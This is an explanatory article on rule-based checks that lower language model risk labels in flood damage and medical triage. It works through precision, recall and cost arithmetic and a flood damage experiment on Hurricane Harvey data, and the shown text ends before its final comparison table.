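# Rule-based downgrade checks on language model risk labels: when they correct errors and when they suppress correct answers

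## How a rule check on a model's risk label works

Cities, hospitals and insurers have more cases to sort by urgency than their staff can examine, and some now use a language model for the first sort. The model reads a case, such as the measurements from a flooded neighbourhood or a patient's message, and assigns it a risk label from a short ordered scale, such as low, medium and high. It usually also writes a short explanation, called the rationale. Designers may add a fixed rule that checks the result and then keeps the label, changes it or holds the case for a person to review.

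A downgrade check is a rule that can keep or lower a label but never raise it. Designers add one to deal with over-severe labels, which are above the true risk level. In medicine, this error is called over-triage, and the opposite error, an under-severe label, is called under-triage.

### One invented case

Suppose a city has more flooded streets than inspectors. A model labels each street's risk using the rainfall, the peak depth of water, the height of the ground floors above the road and the number of past insurance claims. Mill Street had 280 mm of rain, 40 cm of water, ground floors 90 cm above the road and 22 past claims. The model labels it high, and its rationale cites the extreme rain and the many past claims. The city's engineers have added a rule that lowers a high label to medium if the ground floors were at least 30 cm above the water. On Mill Street they were 50 cm above it,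 so the final label is medium and the street moves down the inspection list. An inspector later finds soaked garages and dry living rooms, which the city counts as medium damage. This is a correction, because the rule changed a wrong label to the right one. If she had found no damage, medium would still have been too severe but closer than high, and the change would have counted as a partial correction.

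Canal Row has the same four figures, and the model also labels it high. That label was right, because a fast current washed the soil from under the foundations, but the rule lowers it anyway. This is a false downgrade, the lowering of a label that was already right or too low. The model also labels Station Road high, but pumps cleared the water within the hour and the damage was only medium. The rule leaves that label alone because the ground floors have no clearance above the road, so this is a missed error. A badly damaged street that the model labels low is also a missed error, and no downgrade check can correct it.

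The rule worked as written on both Mill Street and Canal Row. The streets differed in the speed of the current, which was not among the rule's inputs. The trigger rate, the share of all cases whose label the rule changes, would not have exposed the problem either, because it counts corrections and false downgrades alike.

### What rules do and what they read

A rule can change a risk label in several ways, including lowering or raising it. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that lowers a flood damage label by at most one level when the model's own explanation gives it weak support. Rules that raise labels are older than language models. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* is the manual for a five-level scale that most US emergency departments use. Under this manual, the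 triage nurse checks vital signs last and considers a more urgent level if a reading is outside the limits. A baby up to 28 days old with a temperature above 38 °C must be placed in at least the second most urgent level.

A rule can also block an instruction when the combined risk score is too low to do so. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a system that scores each instruction to a robot on three dimensions of risk and combines the scores. An instruction that scores 0.9 on one dimension and zero on the other two gets a combined score of only 0.36. That score would only make the system ask for clarification, even though it has no record of the target the robot should move towards. A hard ceiling on each dimension rejects the instruction outright.

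The remaining option is to refer the case to a person. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) recommends that a senior nurse confirm every Critical and High label before the patient joins the queue. The nurse would catch labels that are too severe, but she would never see a patient whom the model had wrongly labeled Medium, which is presumably why the paper also recommends a rule that flags anyone who has waited too long. A hard stop holds a case for human review regardless of the model's label, for instance because a message mentions chest pain.

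Rules also differ in what they read. The nurse's rule reads only the label. The invented flood rule reads both the label and the input data, so it can use a fact that the model ignored. Other rules read the rationale, often by checking it against a cue list, which is a fixed list of words or phrases such as "minor" or "shallow". A rule can also compare the case with similar past cases whose outcome is known, as Huang and colleagues' rule does with neighbouring areas when the evidence is thin. A rule that reads the rationale has only the model's description of the case, so if that description leaves out the fast current on Canal Row, a cue list can't detect it.

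### Correcting the model and replacing it

In all of these designs except the purely human scale, the model proposes a label and the rule then acts on it. In some similar-looking systems, the model instead answers questions and a rule sets the label from the answers. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes one for telephone triage. The model picks one of 314 nursing guidelines and answers its yes-or-no questions, which run from most to least urgent. The first "yes" fixes the recommendation, so the model never chooses a level of care itself. On 566 written scenarios, the system was right 95% of the time, against 47% for the same model without the guidelines, and over-triage fell from 44% to 2%. The comparison somewhat favors the design, because the guidelines' publisher wrote the scenarios and built each one to test a particular question in a particular guideline.

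In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of detecting emergencies in their messaging service for new and expectant mothers. The service first used a model with a flat list of danger signs, which caught 56.5% of the emergencies in a test set of 427 messages. They then had the model extract only symptoms and context and left the decision to rules written by clinicians, which raised the share caught to 81.0%. When they gave the model the same rules and let it decide, it caught 83.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful on this sample. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the rules, while moving the decision out of the model mainly made the system easier to inspect.

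*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a computer security system that goes even further. Its rule engine sets the severity of an alert before the language model runs, and the model only adds advice. Success in systems like these is weak evidence that a downgrade check works, because the check starts from the model's label and can only lower it.

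Filters for offensive or dangerous content also differ from checks on risk labels, because they classify a piece of text. The test prompt in *ForeSight* (2026), for example, has a model mark another model's output as safe or harmful, where the harm is what the text might enable. A risk label describes something outside the text, such as a wet house or a sick child, so somebody can in principle find out whether it was right. The software for the two can still be nearly identical. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a programming recipe from the workflow software maker Temporal, uses content moderation as its worked example but also recommends the pattern for approving transactions.

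### Why people add rules

One reason to add a rule check is that models do not always give the same answer twice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 50 short case descriptions, three times each in fresh conversations. All three answers agreed on the level of care in 78% to 96% of the cases, depending on the model. Reducing the randomness in a model's output makes its answers more consistent, but some variation remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models still reversed some of their verdicts at the setting meant to remove random choice, at rates of 2.8% and 7.9%. A fixed rule returns the same output for the same input, but its input here is whatever the model produced that time, so a label that varies between medium and high before the check may still vary after it.

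A rule can also give the same result every time and still be wrong. Jagga and colleagues give the example of a message about a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the clinicians had written the relevant rule only for women enrolled as high-risk, and she was enrolled under general health. The system missed the emergency and would have missed every such message until somebody widened the rule. Models can also be consistent and wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) reduced the randomness of a small model, and agreement between runs on urgent cases rose from about 0.45 to above 0.9, but the model recommended too little care in all of these more consistent answers.

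People also add rules to enforce what a field already knows. Under the protocol that Jagga and colleagues used, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first. A clinician can write that as a one-line rule. A model given only a list of danger signs has to rely on its training to make the distinction, and it may fail to do so.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which concerns advice to students, points out that nobody can verify an audit log if identical profiles can receive different recommendations. A rule at least leaves a definite record of what it changed and why. Temporal's recipe stores the model's original verdict and reasoning inside the override, so a reviewer can see both. An organisation needs that original label to count its false downgrades.

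The main reason to use a downgrade check is to reduce over-severe labels, which send inspectors to dry houses and fill hospital beds. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven models from 2025 with physicians on 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, and all seven tended to assign higher urgency than the physicians did. Some of the higher ratings may be correct, since staff also misapply the triage scale. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* cites studies in which staff assigned the right level 59% of the time. But not every system overrates urgency. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested an assistant whose main fault was under-triage, including 28 of 406 urgent cases, and a downgrade check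 would only have added to that number.

### Why the direction of a change matters

A wrong downgrade takes attention away from a dangerous case, which is worse than the effort wasted by a wrong escalation. Trauma care likewise sets stricter limits on under-triage, the equivalent of a wrong downgrade, than on over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee recommends at most 5% under-triage but suggests that up to 35% over-triage may be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues set similar limits before their test, below 5% for urgent under-triage and below 30% for over-triage.

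Over-triage still does harm because it diverts scarce resources and worsens crowding, which is associated with worse patient outcomes (*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*). So a check that never lowered a risk label would not necessarily be the safe choice. How many corrections justify one false downgrade depends on how much harm each error does. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) proves conditions under which error-detecting rules can improve a model.

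A label wrongly left high is also easier to notice than one wrongly lowered. An inspector sent to an undamaged street reports back the same day. If the rule has moved a damaged street down the list, nobody may visit until the residents complain, and until then the records show an ordinary medium case. People may also be tempted to lower labels because resources are short. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* calls it a dangerous but not uncommon practice for colleagues to press a nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded. The level should reflect the patient's risk. An organisation makes the same mistake when it tunes a downgrade rule until the queue fits the number of beds.

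### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that compares true risk levels with assigned labels. The one below shows 100 invented streets before any rule is applied.

| True level | Labelled low | Labelled medium | Labelled high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Medium | 3 | 24 | 8 | 35 |
| High | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 |

The 76 correct labels are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so accuracy is 76%. Labels above the diagonal are too severe, and those below it are not severe enough. A downgrade check can only move a street left along its row.

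Precision and recall are calculated for one level at a time. Of the 22 streets labeled high, 12 truly are, so precision is 55%. The model found 12 of the 15 streets that are truly high, so recall is 80%. Either measure can mislead on its own. Cai and colleagues point out that always recommending emergency care would have missed no emergency in their test but been wrong in half the cases. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.65 for the high level. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all levels, 0.73 in this table, so the 15 high streets count as much as the 50 low ones.

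Suppose a downgrade check then lowers eight of the high labels to medium. Five of those streets are truly medium (corrections), one is truly low (a partial correction) and two are truly high (false downgrades). Accuracy rises to 79%, macro-F1 to 0.76 and the precision of the high label to 71%, but recall for high falls from 80% to 67%. The rule improves most of the usual measures but puts two more badly damaged streets in the medium queue.

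The choice of average can hide this further. Janiszewski and colleagues weighted F1 by the number of cases at each level, because six of their 14 levels had seven scenarios or fewer and would have dominated a plain average. That is reasonable when tiny groups make the scores erratic. But when the rarest level is also the most dangerous, weighting by frequency plays down the losses that a downgrade check is most likely to cause. In the example above, even macro-F1 rose, and only the recall of the high level showed the damage.

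## What theory says about when a downgrade helps

The check in the last example raised the precision of the high label and lowered its recall. Shakarian and colleagues prove two formulas for the size of these changes. Their formulas are for rules that flag a trained model's likely mistakes and withdraw the label. A downgrade check does the same to the higher label, since a street moved from high to medium is no longer labeled high.

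### Precision and recall after the rule fires

In a hypothetical city, 160 of 1,000 streets are truly high risk. The model labels 200 streets high and is right about 120. The precision of the high label, P, is therefore 120 ÷ 200, or 60%, and its recall, R, is 120 ÷ 160, or 75%. A downgrade rule fires on 50 of the 200 streets, a share f of 25%. Inspectors find that the high label was wrong on 40 of those 50 and right on the other 10, which are false downgrades. The share of fired cases with a wrong label, e, is therefore 80%.

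The high label remains on 150 streets and is correct for 110 of them. Precision has risen to 73.3% (110 ÷ 150), and recall has dropped to 68.75% (110 ÷ 160).

The same bookkeeping works with letters. If the model gives N high labels, PN of them are right. The rule removes fN labels, of which (1 − e)fN were right, so the new precision is (P − (1 − e)f) ÷ (1 − f). Subtracting the old precision leaves:

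change in precision = f/(1 − f) × (e − (1 − P))

In the example this is 1/3 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 13.3 percentage points. For recall, the rule loses (1 − e)fN truly high streets, and the city has PN/R truly high streets in all. Dividing one by the other gives:

loss of recall = (1 − e) × f × R/P

That is 0.20 × 0.25 × 1.25, or 6.25 points.

Whether precision rises depends only on the bracket in the first formula: e must exceed 1 − P, the ordinary error rate of the high label, which is 40% here. Downgrading 50 high labels at random would hit wrong ones about 40% of the time, so precision would stay at 60% while recall fell to 56.25%. A rule with an e of 30% would do worse than random selection, lowering precision to 56.7%. Downgrading more labels makes the change in precision larger in either direction.

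Equivalently, the rule must fire more often on wrong labels than on right ones. In the example, it fires on 40 of the 80 wrong labels and 10 of the 120 right ones. This version of the condition is sometimes easier to check because it needs only a sample of each.

A downgrade check can't raise recall for the high level, and it lowers recall whenever it changes a correct label. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), who proved an earlier version of the formulas, limit this loss when choosing rules in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*. Their models use GPS tracks to predict whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. A program adds conditions to catch as many errors as possible without reducing recall by more than a preset limit. In their tests, the loss of recall stayed within that limit. They suggest that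 the limit could be set separately for each class, and lower where recall matters more. For risk labels, that would mean a very low limit at the top level.

### The same rule with a new model

The value of e depends on both the rule and the model, so it can change even if the rule stays the same. Suppose the city buys a better model that labels 150 streets high and is right about 135 of them. Its ordinary error rate on the high label is 10%. The new model correctly gives a lower label to 39 of the 40 streets that the old model labeled high and the rule correctly lowered. But it still labels high the ten truly high streets that the rule lowered by mistake, and the rule still lowers all ten. The rule now fires 11 times and is right once, so e is 9%, just below the ordinary error rate. Applying the rule therefore reduces precision from 90.0% to 89.9%, and the city loses the same 6.25 points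 of recall as before. Anyone who replaces the model has to measure e again.

A change in the cases can have the same effect. A rule with an e of 50% raises precision in ordinary storms, when 40% of high labels are wrong. In an unusual storm, when 55% are wrong, it lowers precision unless e rises too. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution invariant if it passes the test under every set of circumstances in a given range. They expect this of logical contradictions, such as when a model labels a pictured car both Toyota and American in a scheme where the two exclude each other. The rule about ground floors 30 cm above the water does not detect a logical contradiction, because Canal Row met its condition and was truly high risk.

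### A wrong label and a worse replacement

A rule can correctly flag a label as wrong and still replace it with another wrong label. Suppose that of the 50 streets on which the rule fires, 20 are truly high, 15 are medium and 15 are low. The high label is wrong on 60% of them, so withdrawing it raises the label's overall precision from 60% to 66.7%. But changing all 50 labels to medium reduces the number of correct labels from 20 to 15, because high is the most common true level among these streets.

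Shakarian and colleagues think this is why detecting errors has often proved easier than correcting them. When a well-trained model can't tell a group of cases apart, it gives them all the label that is most often right for the group. A rule may detect that this label is less reliable there than usual, but any other label would be right even less often. With only two levels, this problem disappears, because if one label is probably wrong, the other is probably right. With three or more, lowering a group of cases by one level improves accuracy only if more of them belong at the new level than at the old one.

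They also prove that a downgrade lowers the precision of the level it moves cases to if the share of moved cases that belong there is smaller than that level's existing precision. In the original example, suppose that 22 of the 40 over-severe streets were truly medium and 18 were low, and that the model had already labeled 300 streets medium, 210 of them correctly. The rule moves 50 more streets to medium, 22 of them correctly, so the precision of medium drops from 70% to 66.3% and the medium list becomes less reliable for the inspectors who work through it. Accuracy over the whole city still improves by 12 streets, because the rule corrects 22 labels and makes ten correct ones wrong.

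Xi and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Their rules detected one network's errors almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.984. In a separate test of overall accuracy, adding detection and correction rules left the same network's accuracy unchanged at 75.5% and improved two other networks by a little over one point each. The gains were this small even though the procedure had already discarded any replacement that was right less often than the label it would join.

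Accuracy doesn't measure partial corrections, though. In the group of 20 high, 15 medium and 15 low streets, the labels were off by a total of 45 levels before the downgrade and 35 afterwards. Whether that reduction makes up for five fewer correct labels depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### When the two errors cost different amounts

Suppose that a justified downgrade saves an amount B and a false one costs C. For each case on which the rule fires, it saves eB on average and costs (1 − e)C. Firing pays only if the saving is larger, which rearranges to:

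e > C/(B + C)

The table applies this to the 50 downgrades in the first example, 40 justified and ten false, and counts everything in units of B.

| Cost of a false downgrade | Firing pays if e exceeds | Net result of the 50 downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × B | 50% | +30 |
| 10 × B | 90.9% | −60 |
| 100 × B | 99.0% | −960 |

The rule with an e of 80% easily passes the precision test, which requires 40%. It passes the test that weighs harm against benefit only if a false downgrade does less than four times as much harm as a justified one does good. If a false downgrade does 100 times as much, the city should want more than 100 justified downgrades for each false one.

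Doctors have used the same condition for decades to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This threshold equals H/(B + H), the fraction above.

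People who can't say how bad each error is can use the condition in reverse, starting with how sure they would need to be before acting and working out the ratio that implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, an engineer who wants to be 95% sure before moving a street down the list is treating the harm of a false downgrade as 19 times the benefit of a justified one.

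Tuning a rule for accuracy can therefore produce one that is worse than no rule. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) predicted death from heart disease for 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study. They picked the cutoff that best separated those who died from those who lived, a predicted risk of about 31%. For a doctor who weighed the two errors very differently than that cutoff implied, using it was worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. The equivalent of these blanket policies for a downgrade check is leaving every label alone.

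People can easily get B and C wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found this mistake in a widely used set of German loan data. Its cost table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. For a downgrade check, the natural starting point is the model's original high label. B is then the inspection that the city saves, and C is only the extra harm from a later visit, because the flood had already done the rest of the damage.

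The harm from an error also varies from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Likewise, a false downgrade does more harm on a street with a nursing home than on a street of garages, so a rule that makes few false downgrades may still be a bad one if those few are on streets where they do the most harm.

### Referring the case to a person

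The rule so far either keeps the label or lowers it, but it could also pass the case to someone who can look more closely. Researchers call this a reject option, and they call the wider study of systems that answer only some cases selective prediction. The pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in papers from 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for two labels. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, the system should answer only when one label has a probability above 1 − c. For example, if c is 0.2, the probability must be above 80%.

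The same reasoning applies to the 50 streets. Let D be the effort a review takes, in the same units as B and C, and suppose the reviewer always finds the true level. Referring a case then gains eB − D on average, and lowering it automatically gains eB − (1 − e)C, so referral is better when (1 − e)C exceeds D. If D is a fifth of B, referring all 50 streets gains 40 from corrections and uses 10 in review effort, for a net result of +30 at every ratio in the table. Automatic lowering does equally well at a ratio of 1 and much worse at 10 or 100. At a ratio of 10, the rule would need an e above 98% to beat referral, compared with 90.9% to beat leaving the label alone.

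Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get one in ten cases of each kind wrong, they lower one of the ten truly high streets and miss four of the 40 over-severe ones. At a ratio of 10, the city still gains 16. At a ratio of 100, it loses 74 and would do better to leave all 50 labels high. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found a similar limit in tests on 15 datasets about subjects such as fraud, loans and disease. Under their standard settings, referral saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. As they raised the cost of a missed case from 5 to 50 times that of a false alarm, the most worth paying for a review rose from 0.82 to 4.35 times the cost of a false alarm. They tested conventional statistical models, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models, but the arithmetic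 doesn't depend on the type of model.

Referral also needs enough reviewers. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the policy that best protected the rare, high-stakes cases sent 72% of all cases to people. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers the case where nobody can weigh the burden of a referral against the harm of an error, but the review team can handle only a fixed number. Chow also solved this version. A city with room for 20 reviews would send the 20 doubtful streets where a mistake would do the most harm. It would still have to decide about the other 30. At a ratio of 10 or more, it should leave them high unless it can pick out a more reliable subset. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for testing the human review as part of the system, since what matters is how often the final decision is right.

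This works only if something separates doubtful cases from safe ones, and a language model's stated confidence may not. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, had four small models sort 1,000 support tickets into eight queues, each with and without examples in the prompt. When given examples, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. Gupta then adjusted the scores to match how often the models had been right on other tickets. GPT-4o-mini's score became 48% on every ticket, which was closer to its actual accuracy but still gave no way to choose which tickets to refer. Gupta set the penalty for a referral at 1 and for a wrong queue at 5, so the system needed 80% confidence to act alone. Seven of the eight setups referred every ticket, and the other handled only 19 itself. A much simpler classifier trained on 33,486 sorted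 tickets used referral well, reducing its total penalty by 38%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For risk labels, this would allow a much stricter threshold for lowering high to medium than for lowering medium to low.

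### Rules that share the model's evidence

A rule adds most when it draws on information the model didn't have, because it can then fire much more often on wrong labels than on right ones. Before the rule fires, the odds that a high label is wrong are 80 to 120. In the first example, the rule fires on 50% of the wrong labels and 8.3% of the right ones, so it is six times as likely to fire on a wrong label. Multiplying the odds by six gives 4 to 1, so e is 80%.

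Suppose the engineers had measured this factor of six on all the streets in the city, without looking at the model's labels. It carries over to the streets labeled high if the rule and the model err independently, meaning that among streets with the same true level, the rule fires equally often whatever label the model gave. A rule that reads a pump log that wasn't in the model's input might come close to this. A rule about floor height probably would not if the model already takes floor height into account. Such a model has already labeled many streets medium because of their raised floors, and the raised-floor streets it still labels high tend to have another risk factor, such as extreme rain. Among all the streets labeled high, the rule might then fire on 16 of the 80 wrong labels and 18 of the 120 right ones. The factor shrinks to 1.3 and e to 47%. Precision still improves slightly, but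 the downgrades lose money even if both errors cost the same.

If a model made perfect use of its evidence and always chose the most probable level, a rule that used only the same evidence couldn't improve accuracy, because every label would already be the best guess. The rule could still help if some errors did more harm than others and the model hadn't taken that into account. Real models use evidence imperfectly, so a rule can correct a specific mistake, such as the weight that the model gave to past claims on Mill Street. That kind of benefit is the most likely to disappear with the next model.

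Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tested how much a correction program can gain from the same evidence. They trained a second program to find and fix an image classifier's mistakes using only the probabilities that the classifier had assigned. On 1,512 pictures of skin lesions, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.5%, so the classifier's labels had not used all the information in its probabilities. The paper reports a 34% drop in dangerous errors, which include both benign lesions labeled malignant (false alarms) and malignant lesions labeled benign (missed cancers). False alarms fell from 153 to 75, but missed cancers rose from 67 to 70. Removing 78 false alarms while adding three missed cancers is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. On prostate tissue both kinds of error fell, with missed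 cancers going from 136 to 115, so a program that can change labels in both directions does not necessarily reduce recall.

Gupta's ticket experiment gives some evidence that adding a different source helps. He counted how many of the eight language model setups agreed with each answer. This count separated right answers from wrong ones with scores between 0.59 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the vote of the simple trained classifier improved the score for every setup. That classifier was also far more accurate than the language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from using a different source or a more accurate one.

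A rule can use the model's label and still add independent evidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) compares filters that examine a case before the model sees it with filters that also use the model's answer. Filters of the first kind are simple and work with any model, but they often make worse choices because they can't learn where the model tends to fail. A downgrade check works best when it uses both the label and a new fact.

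### What the formulas assume

Shakarian and colleagues' two formulas don't assume independence. They are identities that hold for any set of cases in which P, R, f and e have been counted, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular rule will work. That depends on the size of e, which has to be measured on cases with known outcomes, such as the flood records that Huang and colleagues used. Small counts leave e uncertain. If 40 of the 50 cases where a rule fired had wrong labels, the true value of e could plausibly be between 67% and 89%.

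The formula for costs also assumes that B and C are fixed amounts that don't depend on how likely the label is to be wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the medical version counts the same harm twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. A city could make the same mistake if it called a street high risk because a late visit would do a lot of harm there, and then counted that harm again in C.

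Finally, e is an average, so it can hide groups of cases where the rule performs very differently, and the formulas don't identify those groups. Suppose that ten of the 50 lowered streets lie beside a canal, and that eight of those ten were truly high risk. On the other 40 streets, the rule made two false downgrades, so e is 95%. If the engineers exempt the canal streets, they lose two of the 40 justified downgrades and avoid eight of the ten false ones. At a ratio of 10, the rule goes from a net loss of 60 to a net gain of 18.

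## The flood damage experiment: the rule, the design and the reported results

Huang and colleagues tested a downgrade check by running their system, R2RAG-Flood, with and without the check. The system estimates how badly a flood damaged each part of a county. They tested it with seven language models on data from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Harris County, Texas, in August and September 2017.

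### What counts as damage

The system divides the county into cells of 500 by 500 metres and labels the damage in each one low, medium or high. The true labels come from insurance and aid records, so they measure damage in money, not water depth. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built this measure in *FloodDamageCast* from 41,606 flood insurance claims and 66,366 records from a federal aid program for people with little or no insurance. They counted damage to buildings but not to their contents, capped the largest amounts, scaled every amount to between 0 and 1, and added up the amounts in each cell. Huang and colleagues label a cell low if its total is 0, medium if it is above 0 but no more than 1, and high if it is above 1.

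The labels therefore don't always match what an inspector would expect. One cell near Mallard Lake has a total of 0.046 and still counts as medium. Because a claim adds at most 1, a cell whose only claim is for one wrecked house can't be high, but a cell with many lightly damaged houses can. A flooded house with neither an insurance claim nor an aid record adds nothing to the total. If a model labels a cell of such houses medium, the experiment counts the label as over-severe, even though the model was right about the flood.

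The models receive 14 facts about each cell, including the number and age of the buildings, the population, the height of the foundations, the elevation, the distance to the nearest stream and the number of flood claims in the past 50 years. Thirteen of the facts describe the cell before Harvey, and the other is the maximum rainfall during the storm. Huang and colleagues used 4,614 cells for testing and 10,764 as training records. High damage is the rarest level, at 14.6% of cells.

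### From 14 numbers to a label

Huang and colleagues call the system training-free because it leaves the language model unchanged. The system still uses the training records as worked examples. To prepare each example, the model turns a row of numbers into a short description. It then receives the description and the correct label and writes reasoning that leads to that label.

For each test cell, the system looks for up to three training cells within a kilometre and adds their descriptions, labels and reasoning to the prompt. If it finds fewer than three, it adds typical examples of each damage level and some borderline ones, preferably from the same watershed. The model first decides whether there was any damage, then how severe it was. It writes a rationale of about 200 words and ends with a label.

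One test cell, near Willow Creek, had 146 buildings, about 593 residents, 15 inches of rain and 26 past claims. Its three neighbours, each about 500 metres away, had medium, high and low damage. GPT-4.1 weighed the protection from the cell's height above the nearest drainage channel against the rain and past claims, and correctly predicted medium damage.

The neighbours' labels also come from Harvey. A city would not have such labels during a new storm, because residents file claims after the water has gone. It would have to use labels from earlier storms or from the first inspections, and the experiment tested neither. The results are therefore more informative about filling gaps in a partly surveyed map than about estimating damage during a flood.

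### The text of the rule

The downgrade check lowers a label only if the rationale clearly expresses uncertainty or contradicts the label. It uses three cue lists to detect this.

| Cue list | Number of phrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage | 12 | deep inundation, impassable, major damage |
| Light damage | 11 | shallow, quickly receded, nuisance flooding |
| Uncertainty | 5 | insufficient, ambiguous, unsure |

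The first clause lowers a high label to medium if the rationale mainly matches the light list and does not strongly match the severe list, or if it shows uncertainty about the evidence for high damage. For example, if the model labels a cell high but writes that the evidence for high damage is insufficient, the final label should be medium.

The second clause lowers medium to low and has stricter conditions. A rationale that mainly matches the light list must also clearly not describe severe damage, and one that expresses uncertainty must also describe damage closer to none than to medium. The rule therefore makes it easier to lower a high label than a medium one. It should be harder when false downgrades from high do the most harm.

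The check uses neighbouring cells only when the cell's own description contains very few phrases from the severe list. It then confirms a downgrade from high to medium if the closest neighbours within a kilometre mostly have low or medium damage and their reasoning mainly matches the light list. It confirms a downgrade from medium to low only if the closest neighbours are all low.

The check can lower a label by only one level. If the model labeled an undamaged cell high, the check can at best lower it to medium, which only partly corrects the error. The limit also protects severely damaged cells, since one wrong downgrade can't move a cell from the top of the list to the bottom.

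### Is the check really a fixed rule?

The cue lists are fixed, but the procedure is not purely deterministic. Huang and colleagues put the rule into the prompt and tell the model to adjust its label if the label contradicts the rationale. A simple check of the output then applies the rule to the rationale again. The rule also depends on words such as "mainly", "strongly" and "closer", which have no numerical definition, so two readers could disagree about whether a rationale meets the condition.

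Randomness in the models' output adds more variation. Huang and colleagues ran six models at a temperature of 0.5 and GPT-5-mini at 1.0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and both settings allow some. A second run could therefore produce a rationale with "modest" in place of "minor". Only "minor" is on the light list, so the label could change even though the cell and the rule stayed the same.

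Putting the rule in the prompt also makes it harder to audit. A model that follows the instruction may arrive at medium before it writes any label, so a log of labels before and after the output check would not show that change. In the invented city with the floor-height rule, an engineer can apply the rule to last year's labels and get the same downgrades each time. To reproduce the downgrades in R2RAG-Flood, she would need the saved rationales and an exact record of how the output check interpreted them.

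The check also adds no new facts about the cell. It uses the model's rationale and sometimes the neighbouring cells, which the model has already seen, so the theory predicts that it will help less than a rule with its own source of evidence.

### What happened when the check was on

Huang and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The simplest configuration gives the model only the description of the cell. Adding the neighbours and their reasoning raised macro-F1 for all seven models, and the extra examples either helped or made little difference. The last step switches on the downgrade check and keeps everything else the same, including the test cells and model settings.

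The check changed 1.8% to 5.1% of the labels, depending on the model. Macro-F1 changed by less than 0.003 for every model. Recall for high damage fell for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.030, or 6 to 20 of the 674 severely damaged test cells. At the lower end, the check changed 2.0% of GPT-4.1's labels, and the model's recall for high damage fell from 0.448 to 0.439. At the upper end, it changed 5.1% of DeepSeek-R1's labels, and recall fell from 0.488 to 0.458.

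A downgrade check can only lower recall for the top level or leave it unchanged, so the fall in recall for all seven models is weaker evidence than it may seem. The experiment's contribution is to show how large the loss was. Macro-F1 barely reflected this loss, so a team that looked only at that measure would have concluded that the check was harmless.

Huang and colleagues also report a severity score, which is the average score across all labels. A correct label scores 1, a label off by one level scores 0.5, and a label off by two scores 0. Each downgrade raises or lowers its cell's score by 0.5, so a check that changes 5.1% of labels can raise the average by at most about 0.026, and one that changes 1.8% can raise it by at most 0.009. Downgrading a severely damaged cell lowers the severity score no more than an equally large error on an undamaged cell.

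### How the models compare with a trained one

Huang and colleagues compared the full system with a conventional model that learns decision trees from the training records. They adapted this model from one built by Liu and colleagues, using the same 14 facts and three damage levels as for the language models. The table shows the results, with the downgrade check on for the language models. The recall figures for low damage follow from two accuracies the paper reports, one for all cells and one for damaged cells only.

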